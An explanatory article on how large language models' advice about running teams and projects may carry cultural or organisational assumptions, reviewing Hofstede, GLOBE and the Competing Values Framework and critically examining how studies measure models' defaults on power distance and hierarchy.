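# Cultural and organisational bias in AI advice on work processes

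## What counts as a cultural or organisational assumption

A large language model (“model” below) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Organisations use models to draft project plans, governance rules and methods documents, and managers ask them how to run a team or handle a delay. Any answer has to assume something about how people work together, such as who decides, who is accountable, how someone raises a disagreement, and how closely everyone should follow procedures. Those assumptions differ between countries, and between organisations in the same country. Cultural and organisational bias here means a systematic tendency to favour some of these assumptions over others.

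A team lead tells an AI that a project is running two weeks late and asks for a recovery plan. One competent answer has the project manager draft a new schedule and take it to a steering committee for approval. The manager is responsible for the delay, team members bring problems to the manager, who reports them upwards each week, and every change of scope goes into a signed log. Another competent answer has the whole team meet on Monday morning to decide together what to drop. They share responsibility for the delay, anyone may tell the client that a feature won't arrive, and the new plan is a list on a shared board. Either plan might rescue the project. The facts of the delay don't favour one over the other, and the team lead didn't say what sort of organisation this is.

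### National culture and organisational culture

Geert Hofstede, the Dutch researcher whose cultural dimensions are used in many tests of AI models, defined culture as a "collective programming of the mind" that sets the members of one group apart from another. The group may be a nation or an organisation. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he explains that nations differ mostly in values, meaning strong feelings about what is normal, decent or dangerous. Children absorb these before about age ten from parents who learned them the same way, and they take generations to change. The differences between organisations are mostly in practices, which are the visible habits, symbols and rituals that people pick up at work as adults and can later unlearn.

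Hofstede's evidence for the split came from 20 units in ten Danish and Dutch organisations. His team held 180 long interviews, surveyed staff at every level, and found small differences between units in values and larger ones in practices. This evidence is narrow, and both countries score low on acceptance of unequal power. *The organizational culture project*, a page on Hofstede's website, says status issues probably play out very differently elsewhere.

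Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, used data from GLOBE, a large international study of culture and leadership, to estimate how much organisational practices vary with country and national culture. On average, an organisation's country accounted for 23% of the variance in its practices. This is an upper limit for national culture, since countries also differ in law, markets and labour relations. National culture scores explained 27% of the country-level variance, or about 6% of the total. For practices to do with unequal power, country accounted for 28% of the variance and national culture for 9%. For reliance on rules, country accounted for 26%, and national culture explained no statistically significant share of it.

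Gerhart also revisited an older study of 288 organisations in the United States, Brazil and India. Only 59 had cultures that clearly matched the national one, 67 clearly rejected it, and the rest mixed the two. So a flat firm is not unusual in a country where most people accept steep hierarchies. GLOBE's researchers put more weight on the link between national and organisational culture. Hanges Lab's *The GLOBE Project* lists the influence of societal culture on organisational practices among the main findings, with the qualification that its importance varies by industry. The two readings are compatible, because six per cent of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, which is a real relationship but a poor basis for guessing how one particular firm works. A prompt that mentions only that a team is in Seoul therefore provides little evidence of how that team makes decisions.

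### The three schemes researchers use

Hofstede's dimensions came out of more than 100,000 questionnaires that employees of IBM subsidiaries filled in across 40 countries. He first tried to analyse the answers person by person and got nowhere; they made sense once he compared country averages. The current version has six dimensions, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Three bear most directly on advice about work:

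- Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society or organisation accept and expect unequal power.
- Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, is how far responsibility and loyalty attach to the person and not to the group.
- Uncertainty avoidance is how strongly people prefer structure to ambiguity.

The other dimensions are masculinity versus femininity, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Researchers dispute how well any such score captures a country, and Hofstede himself says the scores describe societies, not the people in them. Japan's score is therefore not evidence of what a particular Japanese project manager wants. Applying the national dimensions to individuals is a common mistake, and a review cited by BBVA OpenMind found it in 100 of 180 studies that used his framework.

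GLOBE, which Robert House founded in 1991, surveyed over 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies. As described in GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study*, each society gets two scores on each of nine dimensions, one for how things are and one for how people think they should be. The researchers then grouped the societies into ten clusters. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026), which tests how models choose between culturally different pieces of advice, uses all ten: four European clusters (Nordic, Germanic, Latin and Eastern), two Asian ones (Confucian and Southern), and one each for the Anglo countries, Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East with North Africa.

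Because GLOBE scores both current practice and what people want, "fits the local culture" can mean two things, and researchers have to choose which they mean. In *Confucian Asia*, a GLOBE cluster that includes China, Japan, South Korea and three other societies, power distance is high in practice. People there want much less of it, though the level they want is still one of the two highest among the clusters. A recovery plan that plays down rank would clash with how offices there run, but it would move some way towards what people in them say they would like.

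The same term can also have different definitions. GLOBE defines uncertainty avoidance as reliance on norms, rules and procedures. In *The 6D model of national culture*, Hofstede's version is about unease with the unknown and has nothing to do with following rules, although it correlates with the number of laws across countries. Two studies can therefore both report that a model leans towards uncertainty avoidance while describing rather different things.

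The Competing Values Framework describes organisations rather than countries. One axis runs from flexibility to control, or stability, and the other from an internal focus on holding the organisation together to an external focus on markets and competitors. Together they give four types, which Wiese, Lehmann and Beckmann (2024) call group, developmental, rational and hierarchical in *Organizational culture and the usage of Industry 4.0 technologies*. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) use the more familiar names in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, where they ask models to answer as an employee of each type. The last column below is an illustration and not part of the framework.

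| Type | Axes | What it prizes | A recovery plan in its spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clan (group) | Flexible, internal | Trust, teamwork, participation | The team talks through the delay and shares out the work |
| Adhocracy (developmental) | Flexible, external | Innovation, autonomy, risk-taking | Someone tries a different technical route |
| Market (rational) | Stable, external | Goals, performance, productivity | Cut whatever the client won't pay for and hit the date |
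| Hierarchy (hierarchical) | Stable, internal | Structure, clear roles, control | Revise the baseline, log the change, get approval |

Ontrup and colleagues note that these types can coexist in one organisation, with some values more prominent than others. For example, a firm might run its payroll as a hierarchy and its research group as an adhocracy.

### Four meanings of "hierarchical"

The hierarchy type in that table is mostly about rules and clear roles. In everyday use, "hierarchical" also suggests a boss whom nobody contradicts, and switching between senses causes a good deal of confusion about models. People use the word for at least four separate things.

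Centralisation is how far decisions stay at the top or centre of an organisation. Deference is people's reluctance to contradict a superior, which is close to what power distance measures. A single accountable owner is one named person who answers for a result. Heavy formal procedure, which organisation researchers call formalisation, means written rules, templates, logs and sign-offs. The recovery plan with the steering committee had all four, which may be why they seem to belong together.

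Formal rules, centralised decisions and many levels of management often don't go together. *Dimensional research on organization structure* (Wagner, 2021) pooled 346 correlations from 155 publications to see which features of organisations occur together. In research from 1998 to 2020, formalisation and decentralisation were practically uncorrelated (an average of −0.03 across 35 samples), so knowing that a firm writes everything down tells you almost nothing about where it takes its decisions. When the sociologist Peter Blau studied 53 government employment agencies, the ones with more formal rules were less centralised, plausibly because written rules let senior managers delegate decisions without losing control of them. Taller organisations were more decentralised in the older studies (a correlation of 0.24) but less decentralised in the later ones (−0.20, though from only five samples).

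An organisation can give each decision a single owner without centralising authority. GitLab, a software company that publishes its internal handbook, assigns every decision to a "directly responsible individual". GitLab's *Still a Startup* says that anyone may contribute ideas while the owner gathers information, and that the owner then decides alone. GitLab's *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)* adds that the owner need not explain the decision or convince anybody. The owner's authority comes with the assignment and not with rank, so the arrangement calls for little deference to superiors, even though it sounds autocratic. In GitLab's *DRI responsibilities*, for example, the owner is a team member who knows the area well and decides its priorities, and in that team the owner does explain those decisions in a written comment. These rules come from a handbook, so GitLab is not an example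 of an organisation without written procedure. The company also describes the deciding phase as borrowing the best of hierarchical organisations, so a reader who scores texts for "hierarchy" could easily mark its rules as hierarchical.

Whole societies can rely on formal procedure without deference to authority. GLOBE's *Nordic Europe* covers Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which have the lowest power distance of any cluster and very high scores for reliance on rules and procedures. For the same reason, Gert Jan Hofstede (2021) treats power distance and uncertainty avoidance as two separate axes, which combine to give four kinds of society: markets, machines, pyramids and families.

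Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, distinguish enabling formalisation, which helps employees do their tasks better, from coercive formalisation. A checklist that lets a new engineer restart a failed server at night is enabling, while a form that makes the same engineer wait for three signatures is coercive. A risk log in a model's recovery plan doesn't alone show which kind of formalisation the plan would create for the team, and it is no evidence at all of an assumption that people keep quiet in front of their boss.

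### Default, mismatch and harm

A default is what a model recommends when the prompt doesn't mention the country or the organisation. Every model has defaults, because a plan for a late project, for example, must assign the decision to some person or group. A mismatch is a gap between what the model recommends and the norms of the people who will use the advice, so the same plan can suit one office and clash with another. Rahman and Salam say they prefer to call the leanings they measure "cultural trends" rather than "biases", because a leaning need not entail harm, although they call them "clear biases" in their abstract.

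Harm requires that somebody end up worse off. If a team that normally decides for itself receives the steering-committee plan and its lead deletes only the line about the committee, the mismatch takes half a minute to fix. If the team instead waits ten days for a committee to convene, the mismatch has further delayed an already late project. Advice that fits perfectly can also cause harm. In a firm where nobody reports bad news to superiors, a plan that respects this custom may keep the delay hidden until it is too late to fix. Claims about defaults, mismatches and harm also require different evidence. Questioning a model can establish a default, but showing a mismatch requires data on the users' norms, and showing harm requires finding out what happened after people took the advice.

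A model's defaults form during training, which has two main stages. In the first, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of each passage in a vast body of text, much of it from the web and books. The model can then continue almost any document, including a project plan, in the way such documents usually go. In the second stage, the developer turns the model into an assistant, usually by training it on example requests with good answers and then by preference tuning. In preference tuning, people, or other models following written guidelines, judge which of several answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A tendency to favour plans with clear owners and numbered steps could come from the documents in the first stage or the judges in the second. The user's prompt comes after training and steers the answer without changing the trained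 model.

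## How a model's cultural defaults are measured

To find a model's default, researchers question it without naming a country or an organisation and convert its answers into numbers. They can give the model a questionnaire written for people, make it choose between ready-made options, or let it write advice and score the text. Results for the same model can differ greatly between these methods, so interpreting a claim that models are "hierarchical" requires knowing which method was used.

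### Giving the model a questionnaire

Many studies use the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), Hofstede's own questionnaire, which is free for research. It has four questions for each of his six dimensions and six more about the respondent. The power distance questions in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) all concern bosses:

- Item 02: in an ideal job, how important is it to have a boss you can respect? (1 = utmost importance, 5 = very little or none)
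- Item 07: how important is it that your boss consults you on decisions about your work? (same scale)
- Item 20: in your experience, how often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? (1 = never, 5 = always)
- Item 23: should organisations avoid at all cost giving some subordinates two bosses? (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree)

The researcher averages the answers to each item and puts the averages into a formula, which Luther and Brown (2025) reproduce from the manual in *The American Ghost in the Machine*:

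PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

PDI is the power distance index, and m07 is the mean answer to item 07. Since 1 stands for "utmost importance", a high m07 means that respondents care little about being consulted, which raises the score. The score also rises if they care a lot about respecting their boss (low m02), if subordinates are often afraid (high m20), and if they object strongly to having two bosses (low m23). *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) explains that the weights of 35 and 25 scale the answers to an index of about 0 to 100. The constant C shifts every score by the same amount.

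Suppose a model averages 1.6 on item 02, 2.0 on item 07, 2.8 on item 20 and 3.2 on item 23. The first bracket is 0.4, which adds 14 points, and the second is −0.4, which subtracts 10. The model therefore scores 4 + C.

Whether this model's score is low depends on the constant C. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sets every constant to zero, which would make the score 4. Luther and Brown chose constants that centre the scores on 50, and if that required C = 50, the same answers would give 54. The constant makes no difference when comparing nations, as Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, but a single score means very little. The formula also magnifies small changes. If the average answer to item 07 moves from "very important" to "of moderate importance", the index rises by 35 points.

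The four items also mix several senses of "hierarchical". Item 20 is about deference, item 07 is closer to centralisation, and item 23 is about a single line of command, which a fairly egalitarian team might also want. None of them covers who should approve a recovery plan.

A model has no boss and no experience of subordinates, so researchers adapt the survey questions. Khan and colleagues put them in the third person, and Luther and Brown reworded each one slightly so that every model would answer. Luther and Brown also asked each question 50 times, because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents per population, and set the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to its maximum to get varied answers. But 50 runs of one model aren't much like 50 people, because how much the runs vary depends partly on the temperature the researcher picks.

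### Making the model choose

A test can instead describe a situation and offer the model two courses of action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *CDEval* by having GPT-4 write questions of this kind and then checking them by hand. The resulting 2,953 questions cover Hofstede's six dimensions in seven areas of life, including work. For power distance, a model's score is the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that it picks the option reflecting high power distance.

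The test covered 17 models, all long superseded. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on power distance overall and 0.19 on the work questions, so at work it chose the more egalitarian option about four times in five. Its other work scores were 0.44 for individualism, a slight lean towards the group, and 0.37 for uncertainty avoidance. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.28 on power distance, while Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a Chinese model, averaged 0.54. Even in 2023, the best-known models did not favour hierarchy on this test. However, GPT-4 wrote the questions and may have made the egalitarian options sound more attractive.

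A model can favour an option simply because it is listed first. Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 which of two sets of items was more similar to another set. According to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), the models chose the first option 63% of the time across 5,447 prompts, and 64.29% of the time in a simpler version with 64,800 trials. An unbiased model would choose it half the time. Telling the models that order didn't matter made no significant difference.

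If a test always listed the steering-committee plan before the team-meeting plan, a model with no preference between them would pick the committee about 64% of the time because it favours the first option. A careless researcher would report this as a preference for hierarchy. Repeating the test with the order reversed would lower the committee's share to about 36%, making the average 50%. Brucks and Toubia averaged over randomised prompts and got almost exactly this result, with 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama.

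With more than two options, trying every order soon becomes impractical. Four options have 24 possible orders, and the ten in a test such as CCD-Bench have more than 3.6 million. A Latin square is a small set of orders in which each option appears exactly once in each position. For the four recovery plans of the Competing Values Framework, four prompts are enough:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
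|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Clan | Adhocracy | Hierarchy | Market |
| Prompt 2 | Adhocracy | Market | Clan | Hierarchy |
| Prompt 3 | Market | Hierarchy | Adhocracy | Clan |
| Prompt 4 | Hierarchy | Clan | Market | Adhocracy |

Every plan comes first once, so none gains an overall advantage from its position. In this square, each plan also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which guards against effects from the plan the model has just read. The square balances the average but doesn't make individual answers more trustworthy. A model that always picked the first option would choose each plan 25% of the time and look even-handed, so a study should also report how often the choice changes when the order does.

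Wang and colleagues reversed the order of the options for every question and used three question styles. They gave more weight to the styles in which a model kept its answer when the options were reversed. This is sensible for any one model, but it makes models harder to compare because their scores can come from different question styles. One of the Qwen models got nearly all of its score from questions answered with "A" or "B", whereas ChatGLM2-6B got 99% of its score from questions where it had to repeat the chosen option word for word.

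Balancing the order doesn't help if the model has no preference to begin with. Khan and colleagues retested an earlier finding, unrelated to work, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral point, but chose "no preference" for every pair of countries once that option was added. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of ten questions per dimension without the answer options, it discussed both sides and favoured neither in about five-sixths of its answers. A manager who asks GPT-4 an open question might therefore never see the preference that a forced choice brings out.

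### Scoring free-text advice

Free-text answers are closest to what users receive, but someone has to score them. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested four American and four Chinese models with both a questionnaire and free-text questions. The questionnaire placed the model in one of 489 roles, such as a middle manager in a particular kind of company, and had it rate GLOBE's 75 survey statements from 1 to 7. The researchers also wrote or generated 900 free-text questions, 100 for each GLOBE dimension. One describes a new employee who notices a problem in a senior leader's plan, and asks whether the model would say anything.

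| Power distance (1–7) | Questionnaire | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 4.70 | 2.53 |
| US models | 3.41 | 2.45 |

The Chinese models look much more accepting of unequal power (power distance) when measured by questionnaire, but the difference almost vanishes in free text. Karinshak and colleagues trust the free text more, because some models seem to favour one end of a rating scale whatever the question. GLM-4, a Chinese model, averaged above 5 on all nine dimensions. It had the highest power distance score of the four Chinese models by questionnaire (6.44) and the lowest in free text (2.19).

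Eight models answering 900 questions produce 7,200 texts, too many for most research teams to read closely, so Karinshak and colleagues used AI judges. An AI judge is a model that reads a text and a description of what high and low scores look like, then gives the text a score. They used four judges (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b) and combined the ratings with weights fitted to 144 answers that people had scored. GPT-4 got a weight of 0.62 and Claude 0.43, while the two Chinese judges got almost no weight. The fitted formula also subtracted 0.37 points from the scores of answers in Chinese. This correction is several times the 0.08-point difference between the two groups of models on power distance, so the finding that the groups hardly differ depends partly on the correction being right.

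On 72 further answers, the combined score differed from the human score by an average of 0.64 points. Its R² was 0.88, so it accounted for 88% of the variance in the human scores, but this figure pools all nine dimensions. Free-text answers averaged above 6 on gender equality and around 2.5 on power distance, so judges could do well by giving each answer the usual score for its dimension. Only 24 of the 216 human-scored answers concerned power distance, too few to show that the judges can tell a somewhat deferential answer from a more deferential one.

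The description given to the judges also matters. GPT-4's answer was to tell the senior leader about the problem, respectfully and perhaps in private. Karinshak and colleagues read this as low power distance because the employee speaks up, but someone else might reasonably count the private conversation as deference.

When judges assign labels instead of numbers, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose a person and an AI judge each label 100 recovery plans, and each calls 90 of them "shared" and 10 "top-down". If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 plans. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 88% figure alone would not show that they agree on only four "top-down" plans.

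Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, avoid labelling free text because they consider it too error-prone. Instead, they calculate how likely a model is to write each of a set of replies to real user queries. Earlier research had linked these replies to particular values. This method needs no judge to label the text, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and covers only replies written in advance.

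### How steady the answers are

If a model has a cultural default, trivial changes to a question shouldn't alter it much. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time and varied the format by reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale of 0 to 1.

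The results also depend on how words are picked from the model's probabilities. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares models' answers with those of people in several countries. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and picked words at random according to their probability, its mean squared difference from American respondents was 0.022. When it always picked the most probable word, the difference was 0.188. In the same data, Western countries differ from each other by 0.009 to 0.024, and Germany differs from Iran by 0.069. The model's difference from American respondents was therefore either within the range found between Western countries or more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran.

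Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. For each model and question, they added the variation across repeated runs to the variation across 30 wordings, and compared this noise with the variation between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved another by only 0.11.

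The "signal" in this ratio is the difference between models. If all the models lean the same way, that difference is small and the ratio is high, however steady the shared lean is. The result therefore casts doubt on rankings of models much more than on claims about what they have in common. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in the half that stresses self-expression, as expected from earlier studies of Western bias.

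Measurements of power distance may also be steadier than those of most dimensions. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to express opposite ends of each Hofstede dimension. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results for long-term orientation by 0.77, but those for power distance by only 0.015. Of the four changes they tried, only varying the number of points on the rating scale had a statistically significant effect on power distance, and it was small (0.046). This is mildly encouraging, though rating a deferential cover letter highly isn't the same as recommending a deferential way to run a project.

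### Whether the questions measure one thing

The VSM formula combines four answers into one score, which makes sense only if the answers reflect something in common. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers on a scale vary together. Researchers generally want an alpha of at least 0.70. A negative alpha means that the answers tend to vary in opposite directions.

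In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) ran this check on data from 22,863 people in 57 countries. Across countries, the alpha for the VSM 2013 power distance scale was −0.71, and the scores correlated at only 0.17 with the official country scores for the same dimension. One plausible reason is that some people rate everything in an ideal job as important, including both a boss they respect and being consulted, while the formula subtracts one of those ratings from the other. Most of the participants were students, who may know little about bosses. Even so, a scale that performs this badly with people is a poor starting point for testing a model.

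Models do give consistent answers on some other scales. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) found alphas above 0.70 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on questions about ease of use and intention to buy. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test built around realistic queries, has alphas of 0.76 to 0.96. But researchers have also found low reliability when they prompt models with an organisational culture.

A high alpha can also mislead. Song and colleagues found that models can often tell from the wording which trait a standard questionnaire item measures. When the researchers rewrote the items to make this less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent, so some of the apparent coherence comes from recognising the topic. Libovický found a related problem in the correlations between answers to different questions. The Mistral setup that came closest to Americans on average gave answers that were too rigidly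 correlated, and its pattern of correlations was further from the Americans' (1.62 on his measure) than any two countries' patterns were from each other (0.64 to 0.95).

### From survey answers to advice

Someone who wants a recovery plan from a model most needs to know whether its survey answers predict what it will write. Song and colleagues tested this in eight open models, ranking each model's values by questionnaire and by the replies it was likely to give to real queries. Rankings from two versions of the same questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74, but the questionnaire rankings correlated with those from the likely replies at only about 0.3. In people, however, questionnaire answers helped predict which of the same replies they identified with.

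In all eight models, "power" ranked higher in the likely replies than in the longer questionnaire. For most values, the direction of the gap varied from model to model, so no simple correction would work. Power here is a personal value, not power distance, so its higher rank doesn't show that the models would recommend steeper hierarchies. In *LLM-GLOBE*, moving to free text lowered the power distance scores.

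Researchers still disagree about why models' survey answers differ from their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) suggests the method may be partly responsible, because earlier studies used broad personality traits and collected the survey answers and the behaviour in separate sessions. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) finds a gap even with questions designed for models. Until this is settled, a low power distance score is weak evidence that a model's project plans will be egalitarian, and it is better to look at the plans themselves.

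### National scores as a yardstick

Many studies compare a model's scores with those of countries and report, for example, that the model is closest to the United States. These comparisons depend on the country scores being sound. In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney made the best-known attack on those scores, arguing that Hofstede had assumed the uniform national cultures he claimed to find, and that employees of one company, IBM, could not represent whole nations. Gerlach and Eriksson list similar objections: the IBM staff were mostly male, well paid and highly educated, and the scores leave out variation within countries.

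Hofstede's defence rests on matched samples, which are groups alike in everything measurable except nationality. He argued that because his respondents did similar jobs in the same company, differences between them could reasonably count as national. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a meta-analysis which found that replications matched his original country differences fairly closely, although the match had weakened over time. This supports the original differences more than it supports the 2013 questionnaire, whose scores barely corresponded to them.

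The defence also counts against the way many researchers use the scores with models. Hofstede wrote that studies of new populations can't be expected to reproduce his published country scores, only the differences between countries. He likened comparing scores from unmatched samples to comparing "apples with oranges". Fifty runs of a chatbot are a very poor match for the IBM employees surveyed around 1970. Yet Luther and Brown added up the distances between a model's scores and each country's published ones. Masoud and colleagues compared rankings instead, which is closer to Hofstede's advice, but they had only three places to rank.

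Many studies have applied national dimensions to individuals, an error known as the ecological fallacy. In *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian*, Gert Jan Hofstede (2018), Hofstede's son and collaborator, asks readers to spread the message that the VSM "is not an individual-level questionnaire". A model is neither an individual nor a nation, and nobody has shown that the formula gives a meaningful result for one. Comparing two models, or one model under two prompts, is safer because both sets of answers come from the same procedure.

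The country scores also change. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the United States' individualism score dropped significantly after researchers revised the index, and that several Arab countries got new scores in May 2022. An unchanged model can therefore appear closer to or further from "American culture" in one study than in another.

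## Whether models assume hierarchy

People who claim that models assume hierarchical management usually mean that a model, told nothing about the organisation, will put a boss in charge, send decisions up to that boss and advise everyone else to defer. Some older scores are evidence against this, since GPT-4 chose the more egalitarian option about four times in five on CDEval's work questions. More recent tests are closer to the advice people actually want. Some cover how to run an organisation and others cover how to behave inside one. It helps to separate the two, because a model could reasonably tell a chief executive to delegate more and tell a junior engineer in the same company to be careful about contradicting the chief executive in public.

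### Advice to people who run organisations

*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) reports a test of seven models on seven strategic choices, each with two options. The models were ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. Each model had to pick an option 50 times for each choice, giving 2,450 answers in total. One choice was whether a company should centralise authority at its corporate core, for consistency and scale, or give its outlying units autonomy to respond to local conditions.

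The models leaned towards decentralisation, but it is hard to say how strongly because the article plots one dot per model and gives no percentages. For most of the seven choices, the dots sit close together on one side. The models disagreed much only about whether to look for new markets or get more out of existing ones. On the other choices, they tended to recommend whatever sounds modern, such as a distinctive product over a cheap one, technology that assists workers over technology that replaces them, and the long term over the short term. The researchers call this "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion regardless of the company's situation.

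A manager who asks the same question in an ordinary chat may see a weaker lean. When the researchers swapped the order of the options for GPT-5, the favoured answer became 19% less likely across five of the choices, including centralisation, so part of the lean may come from the order. Forcing a choice also matters, because ChatGPT often recommended doing both when it could answer freely. Romasanta and colleagues regard this as a trap, because a firm that tries to be both cheap and distinctive may end up as neither. Their warning is less convincing for centralisation, where recommending both can be sound advice, since plenty of firms run payroll from head office and let each branch do its own hiring.

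The choice also concerned the relationship between head office and its outlying units, not how managers treat their staff. A supermarket chain could let every shop manager set prices and opening hours, and some of those managers might still tolerate no argument from checkout staff. The experiment is decent evidence that models don't favour centralisation by default, but it provides no evidence about deference.

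A preference for decentralisation also does not guarantee a flat organisation chart. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares human-designed and model-designed structures for teams of AI agents, arranged as a tree with one manager at the top and workers at the ends of the branches. The human designs were the most compact and balanced, and the teams that used them performed best. The model's designs were generally deeper and more uneven, although they came closer to the human ones when a critic supervised the design process.

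The researchers in that experiment required a tree structure, so the model had to put a manager at the top of every team. It did add more levels than people thought necessary. The teams were made up of AI agents, so the result may not apply to offices, and one experiment can't establish a general habit. Still, a model that recommends decentralisation in principle might draw an organisation chart with one layer of management too many, and a researcher who asked only about the principle would miss it.

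### Ten answers to every dilemma

CCD-Bench covers a much wider range of situations. Rahman and Salam took 2,182 open-ended questions from CDEval and had OpenAI's o3 model write ten one-sentence answers to each, one for each GLOBE cluster. The wording did not reveal which cluster an answer belonged to. The researchers then asked 17 other models to choose one answer to each question and explain the choice. A model choosing at random would pick each cluster 10% of the time.

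| Cluster | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

The other four clusters, including both Asian ones, made up the remaining third. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On questions about work, the Nordic share was 20.6%, and the Middle East and North Africa had the smallest share.

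The order of the options doesn't explain this. Models picked the first answer slightly too often for nine of the ten clusters, but they picked Nordic Europe's answers most often when they were listed fourth. The researchers also balanced the order with a Latin square.

The "Nordic" answers are o3's idea of Nordic advice, based on a description of the cluster's GLOBE profile. Five reviewers and a meta-reviewer checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its cluster and differed from the other nine. Their approval doesn't show that a Danish or Finnish manager would give that advice, or that the answers are equally good. Suppose, to invent an example, that o3's Nordic answer to the late project is "bring the team together, agree on what to drop and tell the client openly", while another cluster's answer is "follow the director's instructions and keep the client calm". Many people would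 prefer the first simply because it is more useful. If o3 tended to write the egalitarian answers in the considerate tone that chatbots favour, other chatbots might choose them for their tone.

Favouritism towards OpenAI's own style is a less likely explanation, since an Anthropic model had the largest Nordic share and models from every developer had the same first choice. The preference is modest. The models picked the Nordic answers about twice as often as chance would predict, but on work questions they still chose something else nearly four times in five, so a manager who asks once can't count on getting Nordic advice.

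The models' explanations are harder to interpret. Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned power distance in 48.6% of its explanations, and Anthropic's models cited it more than others did, even though they often chose Nordic answers. Rahman and Salam describe such mentions as appeals to "respect for hierarchy". But their count includes any explanation that cites power distance, even one that praises *low* power distance, so it doesn't measure how often a model defended authority.

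The models seldom appealed to assertiveness, GLOBE's term for being confrontational and forceful in dealings with others. It came up in 5.2% of explanations on average, compared with 38.2% for loyalty to one's own group and 37.1% for performance. The models seem to favour arrangements in which everyone has a say. This matters for what they tell employees, because advice that avoids confrontation can easily look like deference.

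Nordic societies also rely heavily on rules, so "Nordic" shouldn't be equated with informal. A model that favours Nordic answers might do so because of their equality, their orderliness or both, and CCD-Bench can't separate the two effects. The test also used only English prompts and left out specialised reasoning models, so its results may not apply to those models or to questions in other languages, such as Hindi or Arabic.

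### An employee who thinks the manager is wrong

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) reports the result that best fits the popular claim. The audit collected 840 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to ten personal dilemmas, posed on behalf of users from ten countries. Most of the dilemmas were about family, marriage or religion. In the "challenge manager" dilemma, the user is certain that a manager's decision will harm a project, knows a better approach and asks what to do.

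Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a benchmark meant to represent the values of people in the user's country on the same scale. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than local values. The average gap over all ten dilemmas was +0.76. The gap for "challenge manager" was −0.26, and this was the only dilemma whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely below zero. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models are individualist about private life but fall back on deference at work.

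That conclusion would matter a great deal if it were right, because employees everywhere ask chatbots this kind of question, but the wording of the dilemma casts doubt on it. The user disagrees with the manager, but also explains that open objection seems disrespectful in this workplace and can seriously damage a career, and that colleagues recommend keeping quiet. The prompt therefore describes an office with high power distance. A model that advises caution may be assuming that employees should defer, or it may be responding to what the user wrote. Finding the model's default would require asking the same question without those details.

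If an engineer in an office like this believes the manager's recovery plan for the late project will fail, a model might suggest asking for ten minutes alone with the manager, bringing the figures and presenting the alternative as an option. This advice is cautious, but it still gets the objection to the person who can act on it. Karinshak and colleagues counted much the same advice from GPT-4 as *low* power distance, so the two studies could reach opposite conclusions from similar answers.

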